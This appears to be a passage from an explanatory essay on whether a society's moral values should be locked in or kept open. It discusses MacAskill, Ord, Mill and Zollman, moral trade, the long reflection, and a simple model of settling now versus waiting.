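| 0 | 20% |
| 0.01% | 24% |
| 0.1% | 49% |
| 1% | 92% |
| 10% | 99% |

Even a small chance of correction is worth a lot if the society lasts long enough. Raising the chance from zero to 1% adds far more value than raising it from 1% to 10%. How long the society lasts matters just as much. If it lasted only 100 centuries, a 1% chance would give it an average of about 49%.

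The example generously assumes that a society achieves everything attainable once it finds the right view, that it never abandons that view, and that people never move from a mistaken view to a worse one. If the society also had a 1% chance per century of slipping back to a mistaken view, its average would fall to about 58%.

It also assumes the error does no permanent damage. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the first wave of space settlement might claim essentially all the resources anyone will ever have. If the society irreversibly gave half of them to worthless uses before changing its mind, later centuries could reach only 50%, and the average would be about 47%.

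People could also improve their values without ever reaching the right view. A contributor to the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* accepted that the best futures are a narrow target but doubted that society should aim for it. He compared society to a ship drifting through better and worse regions of a sea, and wanted to improve the ship so that it reliably reached better regions, even if it never found the best one. In the example, a society that moved from 20% to 60% and stayed there would average about 56%. That is well below 92%, but it is nearly three times what the society would get if its values were locked in, and it may be much easier to achieve.

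### Estimates of the loss

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill first estimated that the future's expected value, if humanity survives, is below 1% of what it could be. According to Forethought, he then raised his estimate to nearly 10% before settling on 5% to 10%.

This estimate is a judgement, because nobody has observed even one completed civilisation, let alone enough of them to take an average. MacAskill changed it by a factor of five or more after thinking about some arguments, without any new data.

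An expected value of 10% can also describe very different situations. The future may have a one-in-ten chance of being as good as possible and otherwise be worth almost nothing, or it may be certain to achieve a tenth of its potential value. In the first case, most mistaken values are nearly worthless, so the outcome depends on whether people find the right ones. In the second, people will get some of the value whichever values prevail.

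At Tremlett's symposium, Tyler John gave a far lower figure, 0.0001%. He expected our descendants to fill the universe with copies of human minds or with digital slaves, and he considered both very inefficient ways to create value. He also judged by his own exact values, which he thought hardly anyone else shared.

MacAskill replied that it was hard to keep the figure so low after admitting some chance of being wrong. John then supposed that there was a 1 in 30 chance that people with his general outlook would end up agreeing, and that 1 in 20 elites would adopt that outlook. On those numbers, people who agreed with him would get an expected 1/600 of all resources, over a thousand times his original figure. He admitted that he was making the numbers up.

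The estimate of how much value a surviving future would achieve affects priorities a good deal. MacAskill considers a case in which humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and would then achieve 10% of the possible value. Removing the risk to survival would gain 2% of the possible value (0.2 × 10%). Making the surviving future as good as possible would gain 72% (0.8 × 90%), or 36 times as much. If a surviving future would achieve 50% instead, the gains would be 10% and 40%, so the second would be only 4 times the first.

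### Judging under moral uncertainty

Most people who consider these questions will remain unsure which theory is right. They could give each theory a probability and average the results. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with three theories, giving each a probability of one third.

| Outcome | No ceiling and no floor | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling but no floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
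| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The average for common-sense utopia is about 0.53, so a society that converged on easygoing liberal values and built such a utopia would have achieved a little over half of what it could.

However, this average depends on scoring the best feasible future as 1 on every theory, and nothing in the theories requires that. One could equally assume that the difference in value between common-sense utopia and extinction is the same on every theory, and score it as 0.8. The best future would then be worth 8,000 on the theory with no ceiling. Its average would be about 2,667, and common-sense utopia would achieve only 0.03% of that. The society would be judged nearly worthless instead of fairly good, even though the probabilities are the same.

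MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against scoring the best future as 1 on every theory. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe within our reach was over a billion times larger than people had thought. Anyone using this method to judge an act of known size would then have had to give the theory with no ceiling on value less than a billionth of its former weight. It would be absurd for a moral theory to become irrelevant because the universe turned out to be big.

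They then compare a cautious plan with an ambitious one. The cautious plan has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious plan has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. If the best future scores 1 on every theory, the cautious plan is easily ahead and the ambitious one is far worse than extinction, because of the −10,000 in the last column. Adjusting the scales so that a typical spread of outcomes matters equally on each theory puts the cautious plan narrowly ahead. Comparing the theories in pairs and matching them on the cases where they seem to agree puts the ambitious plan far ahead.

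They tentatively conclude that theories that put no ceiling on value should count for more when every option is better than extinction. Staying small would then be a grave error in expectation, even for someone who thinks that value probably has a ceiling. They also mention the reply that people who held such a theory, before learning which universe they were in, would want it to have the most influence in universes where they could create far more value than in ours. On this view, the theory should have very little influence in our universe.

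Nobody can say how much worse one error is than another without settling the scale, but all three theories rank the four outcomes in the same order. Someone who can't choose between the theories can still conclude that a society that stops at common-sense utopia is better than no society at all, and that one whose values lead to the worst feasible future is worse than no society.

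## How to weigh open futures against closed ones

People can find and correct their society's moral errors only while its future is open. Even a small chance of correction is a large advantage if the society lasts long enough. But in an open future people can also lose good values, and they can do a lot of harm while they are making up their minds.

### Openness and diversity

A society can agree about nearly everything and still be able to change its mind, so people who favour open futures need not hope for endless disagreement. Until the 1960s, for example, most geologists believed that the continents stayed put. Once surveys of the sea floor suggested otherwise, nearly all of them switched within about a decade.

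A society can also be full of disagreement that hardly anyone can act on. Under the Peace of Augsburg of 1555, each prince of the Holy Roman Empire chose Catholicism or Lutheranism for his territory. The empire was religiously diverse, but most of its people could choose their faith only by emigrating.

So there are four cases to compare:

| | Values can still change | Values can no longer change |
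|---|---|---|
| People agree | Nearly everyone holds one view, but anyone may challenge it and institutions would respond | One regime enforces its founders' values for good |
| People disagree | Many views compete, and people can move between them | Rival blocs lock in their own values and hold their own stars |

A universe of permanent blocs is closed, though its diversity can make it look open. That diversity does have some value as a hedge. Suppose ten blocs each have an independent 20% chance of having the right values. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, compared with 20% for a single regime. But each bloc controls only a tenth of the resources, so if value grows in proportion to resources, the expected total value is the same as under a single regime. Diversity raises the expected value only if a tenth of the resources is enough to achieve most of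 what matters. A bloc with the right values also couldn't help the other nine, because they would have no way to adopt those values.

A society that can still change its moral views could adopt a better one, but if everybody already agrees, perhaps nobody will come up with one.

### Mill on dissent

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people who silence an opinion assume they can't be wrong about it. One objection is that everybody has to act on beliefs that might be false, and a government that bans fraud isn't claiming to be infallible. Mill answered that people may presume an opinion is true because it has survived every attempt to refute it, but not in order to prevent such attempts. A view's survival is evidence for it only if people are allowed to argue against it.

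John Stuart Mill thought dissent is useful even when the accepted view is right, because people who never hear their beliefs challenged forget the reasons for them and then can't answer a clever bad argument.

Mill still expected the number of undisputed doctrines to grow as people improved, and thought one could almost measure human wellbeing by how many important truths were no longer contested. But he saw that this growing agreement had a drawback, and he wanted teachers to find a substitute for real opponents. He hoped for something like the top left of the table.

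Mill also wanted "experiments in living", in which people try different ways of life, without harming others, and everyone can see the results. This works best when people agree on what counts as success. If the members of a commune are miserable, their neighbours learn something. But on the planet where everyone has given up science and ambition for quiet contentment, all the participants would be satisfied, and Ruth, who thinks a life without discovery is stunted, would have no reason to change her mind. People also choose which experiments to join, so a way of life may suit its volunteers and hardly anyone else.

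### Agreeing too early

An experiment in living produces evidence only while somebody is living that way. If everyone gives up a good idea after some bad luck, they may never learn that it was good.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman illustrates this in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* with four medical researchers and a new treatment. They give probabilities of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 that it is better than the old one, which everyone already understands. Each researcher works on whichever treatment looks better to them, so only the last two try the new one. Each gets a slightly discouraging result, which is 40% likely if the new treatment is better and 60% likely if it is worse. When all four share these results, even the most optimistic researcher's probability falls from 0.66 to 0.46. All four now choose the old treatment, so no more evidence about the new one arrives.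 If the new treatment is better, there is a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4) of losing it this way in the first round.

If the optimist had seen only her own result, her probability would have fallen to about 0.56, and she would have tried again. Without sharing results, both researchers would have given up by the end of the second round only if she got two bad results and her colleague's first result was also bad. The chance of that is 0.4³, or 6.4%.

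Zollman then simulated groups of different sizes, with 10,000 runs for each. Groups in which everyone saw all the results agreed much faster, but they settled on the worse treatment more often than groups arranged in a ring, where each researcher saw only two neighbours' results.

Something similar happened with stomach ulcers. In 1954, a study of more than a thousand patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, and most researchers stopped looking for them. The study used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the idea that bacteria cause ulcers in the 1980s, and later won a Nobel Prize for showing it was right.

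But Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the simulations with a wider range of assumptions and found that knowing less, as researchers in the ring do, helps only when the problem is hard. That means there are few researchers, they collect little data at a time, and the two options are nearly equally good. With ten researchers who each collect 1,000 results per round, and an old treatment that works half the time, the ring's advantage is under two percentage points if the new treatment works 51% of the time, and is gone by 52.5%.

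Isolation is also slow. In one case with 100 researchers, the ring found the better option in every run and the fully connected group in 99.12% of runs, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected group.

Rosenstock and colleagues point out that researchers can avoid early mistakes without ignoring good data. They can demand more evidence before they settle, or some of them can keep testing the less promising option. The need for *transient* diversity, which means that people should disagree for a while and then stop, holds in all the models they discuss. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023) adds that whatever keeps people disagreeing can also do harm by delaying agreement on theories that work.

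It isn't clear whether moral questions are hard in the relevant sense. Billions of people can think about them, which should make isolation pointless. But in these models an option is easy to identify if it produces visibly better results, and a moral view can be far better without doing so. A society whose digital servants are miserable might look exactly like one whose servants are happy, if engineers have trained both groups to smile, and more observations of the same kind wouldn't reveal the difference. The researchers in the models also all want their patients to recover, whereas people who disagree about ethics may disagree about which outcomes are good.

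If the models apply to ethics at all, they support letting small groups keep living by unpopular values while everyone can see the results, but they give little support to keeping societies ignorant of one another. Rosenstock and colleagues also cite work finding that groups with biased members who only want to win others over do better when they are well connected. Cutting communication could therefore leave people more exposed to propaganda.

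### The long reflection and viatopia

MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have proposed that humanity deliberately keep its future open, perhaps for a very long time, in a "long reflection". In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill describes this as a stable state of the world in which people are safe from calamity and debate what the most flourishing society would be. In Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), it is the second of three stages. Humanity first reduces the risk of permanent catastrophe to a low level and keeps it there, then reflects, and only then sets out to achieve its potential.

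MacAskill imagined 10 billion people working on these questions for 10,000 years. If civilisation lasts a billion years, that would take one hundred-thousandth of its time.

*Reflecting on the Long Reflection* examines whether humanity could reach a long reflection, sustain it, or use it to discover the best future. Sustaining it looks especially hard. MacAskill has said that people should reflect for centuries, if necessary, before spreading to other stars. But a single impatient group could launch ships and claim resources that nobody could take back. Preventing this would require somebody with the power to stop anyone anywhere, and they could use that power to end the reflection in their own favour.

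People might also reason worse during a long reflection. Engineers and shopkeepers discover many of their mistakes when bridges fall down or customers leave. Philosophers mostly depend on other philosophers to point out theirs, and a civilisation devoted to moral debate might come to reward whatever arguments its debaters enjoy hearing. It may be better to reflect while getting on with other things. *Long reflection*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a related objection, that it may not make sense to divide humanity's future into two stages and give one priority over the other. It also lists a 2021 post by the economist Robin Hanson titled "'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea".

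MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of "viatopia", which he defines in the same Forethought essay as a halfway stage from which society is heading for a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. Travellers lost in the wilderness can similarly climb to higher ground to look around before they know where they should end up. He contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which picks a final destination and heads for it, and with "protopianism", which ignores destinations and solves the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks utopians have a terrible record, and that protopians will have no way to choose between problems when superintelligent AI brings many at once.

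On this definition, people who disagree about which futures are near-best may also disagree about whether their society is a viatopia. MacAskill tries to get around this by listing things that would be useful for almost any goal, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, low catastrophic risk and the ability to avoid war. (He borrows the idea from John Rawls, who called the equivalent for individuals "primary goods".) But a dictator would find most of these useful too. Other conditions on the list, such as keeping a wide variety of futures possible and arranging debate so that better arguments win over time, do distinguish a viatopia from an efficient tyranny, but they are much harder to bring about. MacAskill calls the list provisional and leaves the details to later essays.

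### Trading without agreeing

Even if people never agree, those who hold the right view might get much of what matters by trading with everyone else. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines moral trade as trade that is possible because the parties have different moral views. In one of his examples, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul cares about global poverty. Paul agrees to become a vegetarian if Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the trade makes the world better.

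People can trade even on the issue that divides them. Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Their gifts would roughly cancel out, so they agree to give both sums to Oxfam, which they both like.

Forethought imagines a similar trade on a cosmic scale. Most people want a common-sense utopia, while a minority are total utilitarians. If the majority take the Milky Way and the minority take every other reachable galaxy, both get nearly everything they want. Suppose the minority start with 1% of all resources. Without trading, they would achieve about 1% of what they hope for. If the majority care only about the Milky Way, the minority can trade their share of it for the majority's share of the other 20 billion or so galaxies, and so achieve almost 100%.

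People can also trade if they want to use the same resources in compatible ways. Suppose hedonists control 99% of all resources, and a minority who value wisdom control the rest. Making every blissful being wise as well would reduce total bliss by 0.5%. If the minority hand over their 1% in return for this, the hedonists end up with 99.5% of the possible bliss instead of 99%, and there is wisdom everywhere.

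#### When trade fails

The galaxy deal fails if the majority's values are also linear, so that twice the resources are worth twice as much to them. They then want the other galaxies as much as the minority do, and unless the two sides can find a use for the galaxies that suits both, the minority get only 1%. Having similar values can make a deal harder to reach. For example, two people who both care about worship but follow different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

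A lot therefore depends on how much the right view's supporters own at the start, compared with others whose values are linear. Forethought's rough guess is that if one person in a thousand is altruistic, altruists might be one in a hundred among people with roughly linear preferences. But altruists disagree with one another, so the share who hold the right view would be even smaller.

Trade also requires that someone with the right view have a share of power. If one person in a hundred holds that view, ten rulers chosen at random would include such a person only about 10% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰). Even when power is spread widely, a majority could ban something that a minority values highly, such as creating new kinds of mind, and the minority could then no longer bargain for it.

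The parties also have to trust each other. Ord notes that Victoria needs to know that Paul is keeping to his diet and that he wasn't about to become a vegetarian anyway. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make unbreakable contracts possible, which would deal with the worry that Paul might break his diet. It is harder to establish what he would have done without the agreement, because even Paul may not know.

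Unbreakable contracts also conflict with openness. Victoria and Paul can end their deal whenever they like, but a deal over galaxies might have to be permanent. People who signed one before they had thought much about ethics would lock in their present values. Yet altruists may be offered the best terms early, when they know least about what to ask for. Forethought observes that people who still lack ordinary comforts might be satisfied with getting them, whereas people who are already very rich may want as many galaxies as they can get.

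Threats are another danger. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. She could threaten to mistreat many animals unless he gives her resources. Whether he agrees or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than if she had never existed. People with the right moral view may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of what they own even if nobody carried out a threat. If people do carry out threats, they could use a small share of resources to do enough harm to cancel out much of the good in the world. A law against such threats would help, but Forethought isn't confident that every side would accept one or that it would last.

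### Questions that might be better closed

A ban on threats would close one question for good, and people might want to close others. If a society already has the right view on something, any change to that view can only make it worse. People may drift away from it by chance, or because a rival view is catchier. They have more reason to close a question the more confident they are in their view and the less they trust the process that would change their minds.

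Experiments can also hurt people who never agreed to them. Mill would have let adults try almost anything at their own risk, but a newly designed mind can't consent to being created. A civilisation that explored every possible kind of mind would presumably create some that suffered terribly, and it might not discover this until it had made billions of them.

Delay also harms people. About 60 million people die each year. If settling a moral question would let a society use a cure or free a group of slaves, the sick and the enslaved suffer while others hold off out of caution.

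Fixed bans on atrocities are probably the strongest case for closing a question. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, forbids torture and slavery even in a national emergency. Germany's 1949 constitution bars any amendment that would abandon its commitment to human dignity. Someone who thinks torture could be justified in rare cases can still support an absolute ban, because people are bad at recognising those cases. Suppose torture is justified in one case out of 1,000, and officials always recognise that case but also wrongly think torture is justified in 2% of the others. They would then be right in about one of every 21 cases in which they think it is justified.

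Likewise, if a clever argument leads to the conclusion that a massacre would be for the best, one of its steps is probably wrong.

But people who think a question is better closed can entrench atrocities as well as bans on them. The US Constitution originally ruled out any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress stop the import of slaves. In 1861, Congress approved an amendment that would have protected slavery in the states from any later amendment, but too few states ratified it.

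One way to reduce this danger is to close off as little as possible. A society can forbid torture and still let anyone argue that the ban is too strict. It can also prefer to ban things that can't be undone. If a ban on creating minds that can suffer turns out to be a mistake, people can lift it later, but nobody can undo suffering that has already happened.

### Whether openness is itself being locked in

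The last item on MacAskill's list for viatopia is enough stability that its structures "cannot be easily overturned". This sounds a lot like lock-in. A society that permanently protects free debate and the right to leave has put at least one value beyond revision. Someone there might conclude after long reflection that people flourish only under a single shared faith, but they could never live in a world that had one.

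Mill held that nobody should be able to sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up all his future freedom. The same argument could apply to a society that votes to abolish debate.

The best defence of treating openness differently is that an open society can close later if it finds good reasons to, while a closed society can't reopen. Anyone unsure which is better should therefore favour staying open for now. But this argument only works if closing remains possible, so it can't justify making openness permanent.

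A society might instead make ending free debate a slow process. Suppose that in each generation there is a 5% chance that a majority wants to end it for bad reasons. If three generations in a row had to approve, and their mistakes were independent, the chance that any given three would all approve for bad reasons would be 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. A majority with good reasons would still get its way if it lasted three generations. The real chance of a mistake would be higher, since parents pass on their errors to their children, but some delay of this kind seems better than either extreme.

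Openness also favours some ways of life over others. A community that values obedience will find it harder to keep its members if they can hear every objection and leave at any time. Its elders could reasonably complain that an open society's rules favour people who like debate.

They could also ask who chose the rules. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) accuses MacAskill and his movement of claiming the authority to legislate for humanity without anyone's consent. People who set up a long reflection would be open to the same charge, even if they meant to leave every later decision to others. It is hard to see how future people could consent, but people alive now could be asked. Crooked Timber also disputes MacAskill's claim that societies are easy to shape early on and become rigid later. If MacAskill is wrong, future people will keep changing their values whatever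 anyone does today, and there is much less reason to worry about closing the wrong questions.

### Settling now or waiting

A simple model shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a society can settle its values permanently now, with a 20% chance of choosing the right ones. The right values are worth 1, and mistaken ones are worth 0.1. Settling now is then worth

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28.

If the society waits and reflects first, its chance of choosing the right values rises to 50%, which would be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. But there is a probability *d* that something goes wrong in the meantime and it loses everything. Waiting is better if

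(1 − d) × 0.55 > 0.28,

which is true as long as *d* is below about 49%. If waiting raises the chance of choosing the right values only to 25%, it is worth 0.325 before counting the risk, and the limit falls to about 14%. If reflection doesn't raise the chance at all, there is no reason to accept any risk. Waiting is therefore only as good as the process that people use while they wait, and a society that expected to drift towards whichever views were catchiest should settle at once.

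These limits are stricter than they look, because a long reflection would have to stay within them for a long time. Over 10,000 years, a total risk of 49% comes to about 0.7% per century, and 14% comes to about 0.15%. In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. If the risk stayed that high, the total would pass 49% within four centuries. This is a good reason to put safety first, as he proposes.

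However, *d* should include only the losses that settling now would have prevented. It should leave out the risk of an asteroid strike, which could destroy a society with fixed values just as easily as one still debating them. It should include wars over values, and takeovers that people would have stopped if they had settled earlier. Counting the whole risk of extinction in *d* makes waiting look worse than it is.

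The answer also changes if mistaken values are worth less than nothing, for example because the society spreads suffering. The answer then depends heavily on what happens when waiting goes wrong. The society might die out, which is worth 0, or fall permanently to a cruel regime, which we can count as −1. The table shows the highest risk at which waiting is still the better choice.

| Value of mistaken values | If waiting goes wrong | Limit if waiting raises the chance to 50% | Limit if it raises the chance to 25% |
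|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Extinction (0) | 49% | 14% |
| −0.1 | Extinction (0) | 73% | 31% |
| −0.25 | Extinction (0) | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | Cruel regime (−1) | 17% | 3% |
| −0.1 | Cruel regime (−1) | 23% | 5% |
| −0.25 | Cruel regime (−1) | 27% | 6% |

In the third row, settling now is worth nothing (0.2 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0), so waiting is better at any risk short of certainty. If mistaken values were even worse, certain extinction would be better than settling now, which few people would accept as a reason to wait. The lower half of the table is more worrying for supporters of a long reflection. If the main danger is that somebody seizes power during the debate, and the debate is unlikely to achieve much, a risk of only a few per cent makes settling now the better choice.

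The model leaves out a third option, settling some questions and leaving the others open. A society could ban torture and threats today while still arguing about what kind of life is best. That should lower *d* without giving up much of the benefit of waiting, provided the society gets the bans right.

### Questions for a writer comparing two futures

A writer comparing an open future with a closed one can easily settle the comparison in advance by how they describe the two. In *Brave New World* (1932), Aldous Huxley gave his hero a choice between a drugged and conditioned World State and a poor, superstitious village. In a 1946 foreword, he called this a defect and said he would now add a third, saner option. Readers who recoil from the World State may be objecting to the drugs and conditioning, so their reaction doesn't show what they would think of a society that had reached the same stability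 through honest argument.

The writer should start with two futures that have equal welfare, violence and technology. If only the closed future has death camps, or only the open one has good medicine, preferring the open future doesn't show that openness is better. Welfare is the hardest to hold equal, because a hedonist and someone who values achievement would measure it differently. It may be safest to make both populations equally happy and equally accomplished. If the writer thinks openness would itself cause more violence, that belongs in the comparison, but as a drawback to argue for later rather than an assumption in the initial descriptions.

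The writer can then ask how people came to agree. In one version of the closed future, rival schools argued for a thousand years, came to the same conclusion and wrote it into law. In another, the side that won a war taught its view to everybody's children. The two societies might now be otherwise identical, but only the first one's agreement is much evidence that its view is right. The origin of people's views also matters in an open future, where the variety might come from real inquiry or from companies selling each customer a flattering philosophy.

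The writer should next ask who can dissent in practice, since a law that permits dissent isn't enough. The writer should follow one dissenter through an ordinary week and ask whether she can find others who agree with her, keep her job, raise her children in her beliefs, or leave with her property. The same question is worth asking about someone who has no voice at all, such as an animal or a digital servant designed to be incapable of complaint.

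The writer should then choose a particular error and work out how each society would discover it. Suppose the minds running everyone's household machines are in pain. Somebody would have to suspect this, find a way to check, tell people who would listen, and persuade them to give up their machines. In the closed future, this might fail at the last step because the law can't change. In the open one, it might fail at the first, because the machines always say they are happy and nobody has thought to doubt it. If neither society would ever find the error, openness is no advantage in that case. An advantage that exists only for errors the writer can't describe deserves some suspicion, though the most serious errors may well be ones nobody has thought of yet.

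Finally, what harm does exploration do, and to whom? An account of the open future should include the failed communes, the children who grew up in them, the good traditions that people abandoned by accident, and the chance that someone takes advantage of the confusion. It should also estimate roughly how much reflection improves people's values and how likely it is to end in disaster, since most of the cases in the table depended on those two numbers.

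A writer can check whether her preference for an open or closed future depends on the values in it by swapping those values. If she prefers the closed future, she can imagine that it had closed on a view she hates, with the same welfare, peace and sincere agreement. If she now prefers the open future, she liked the first version for its values. A writer who prefers the open future can imagine that its people already hold his views and are gradually, freely and politely arguing themselves out of them.
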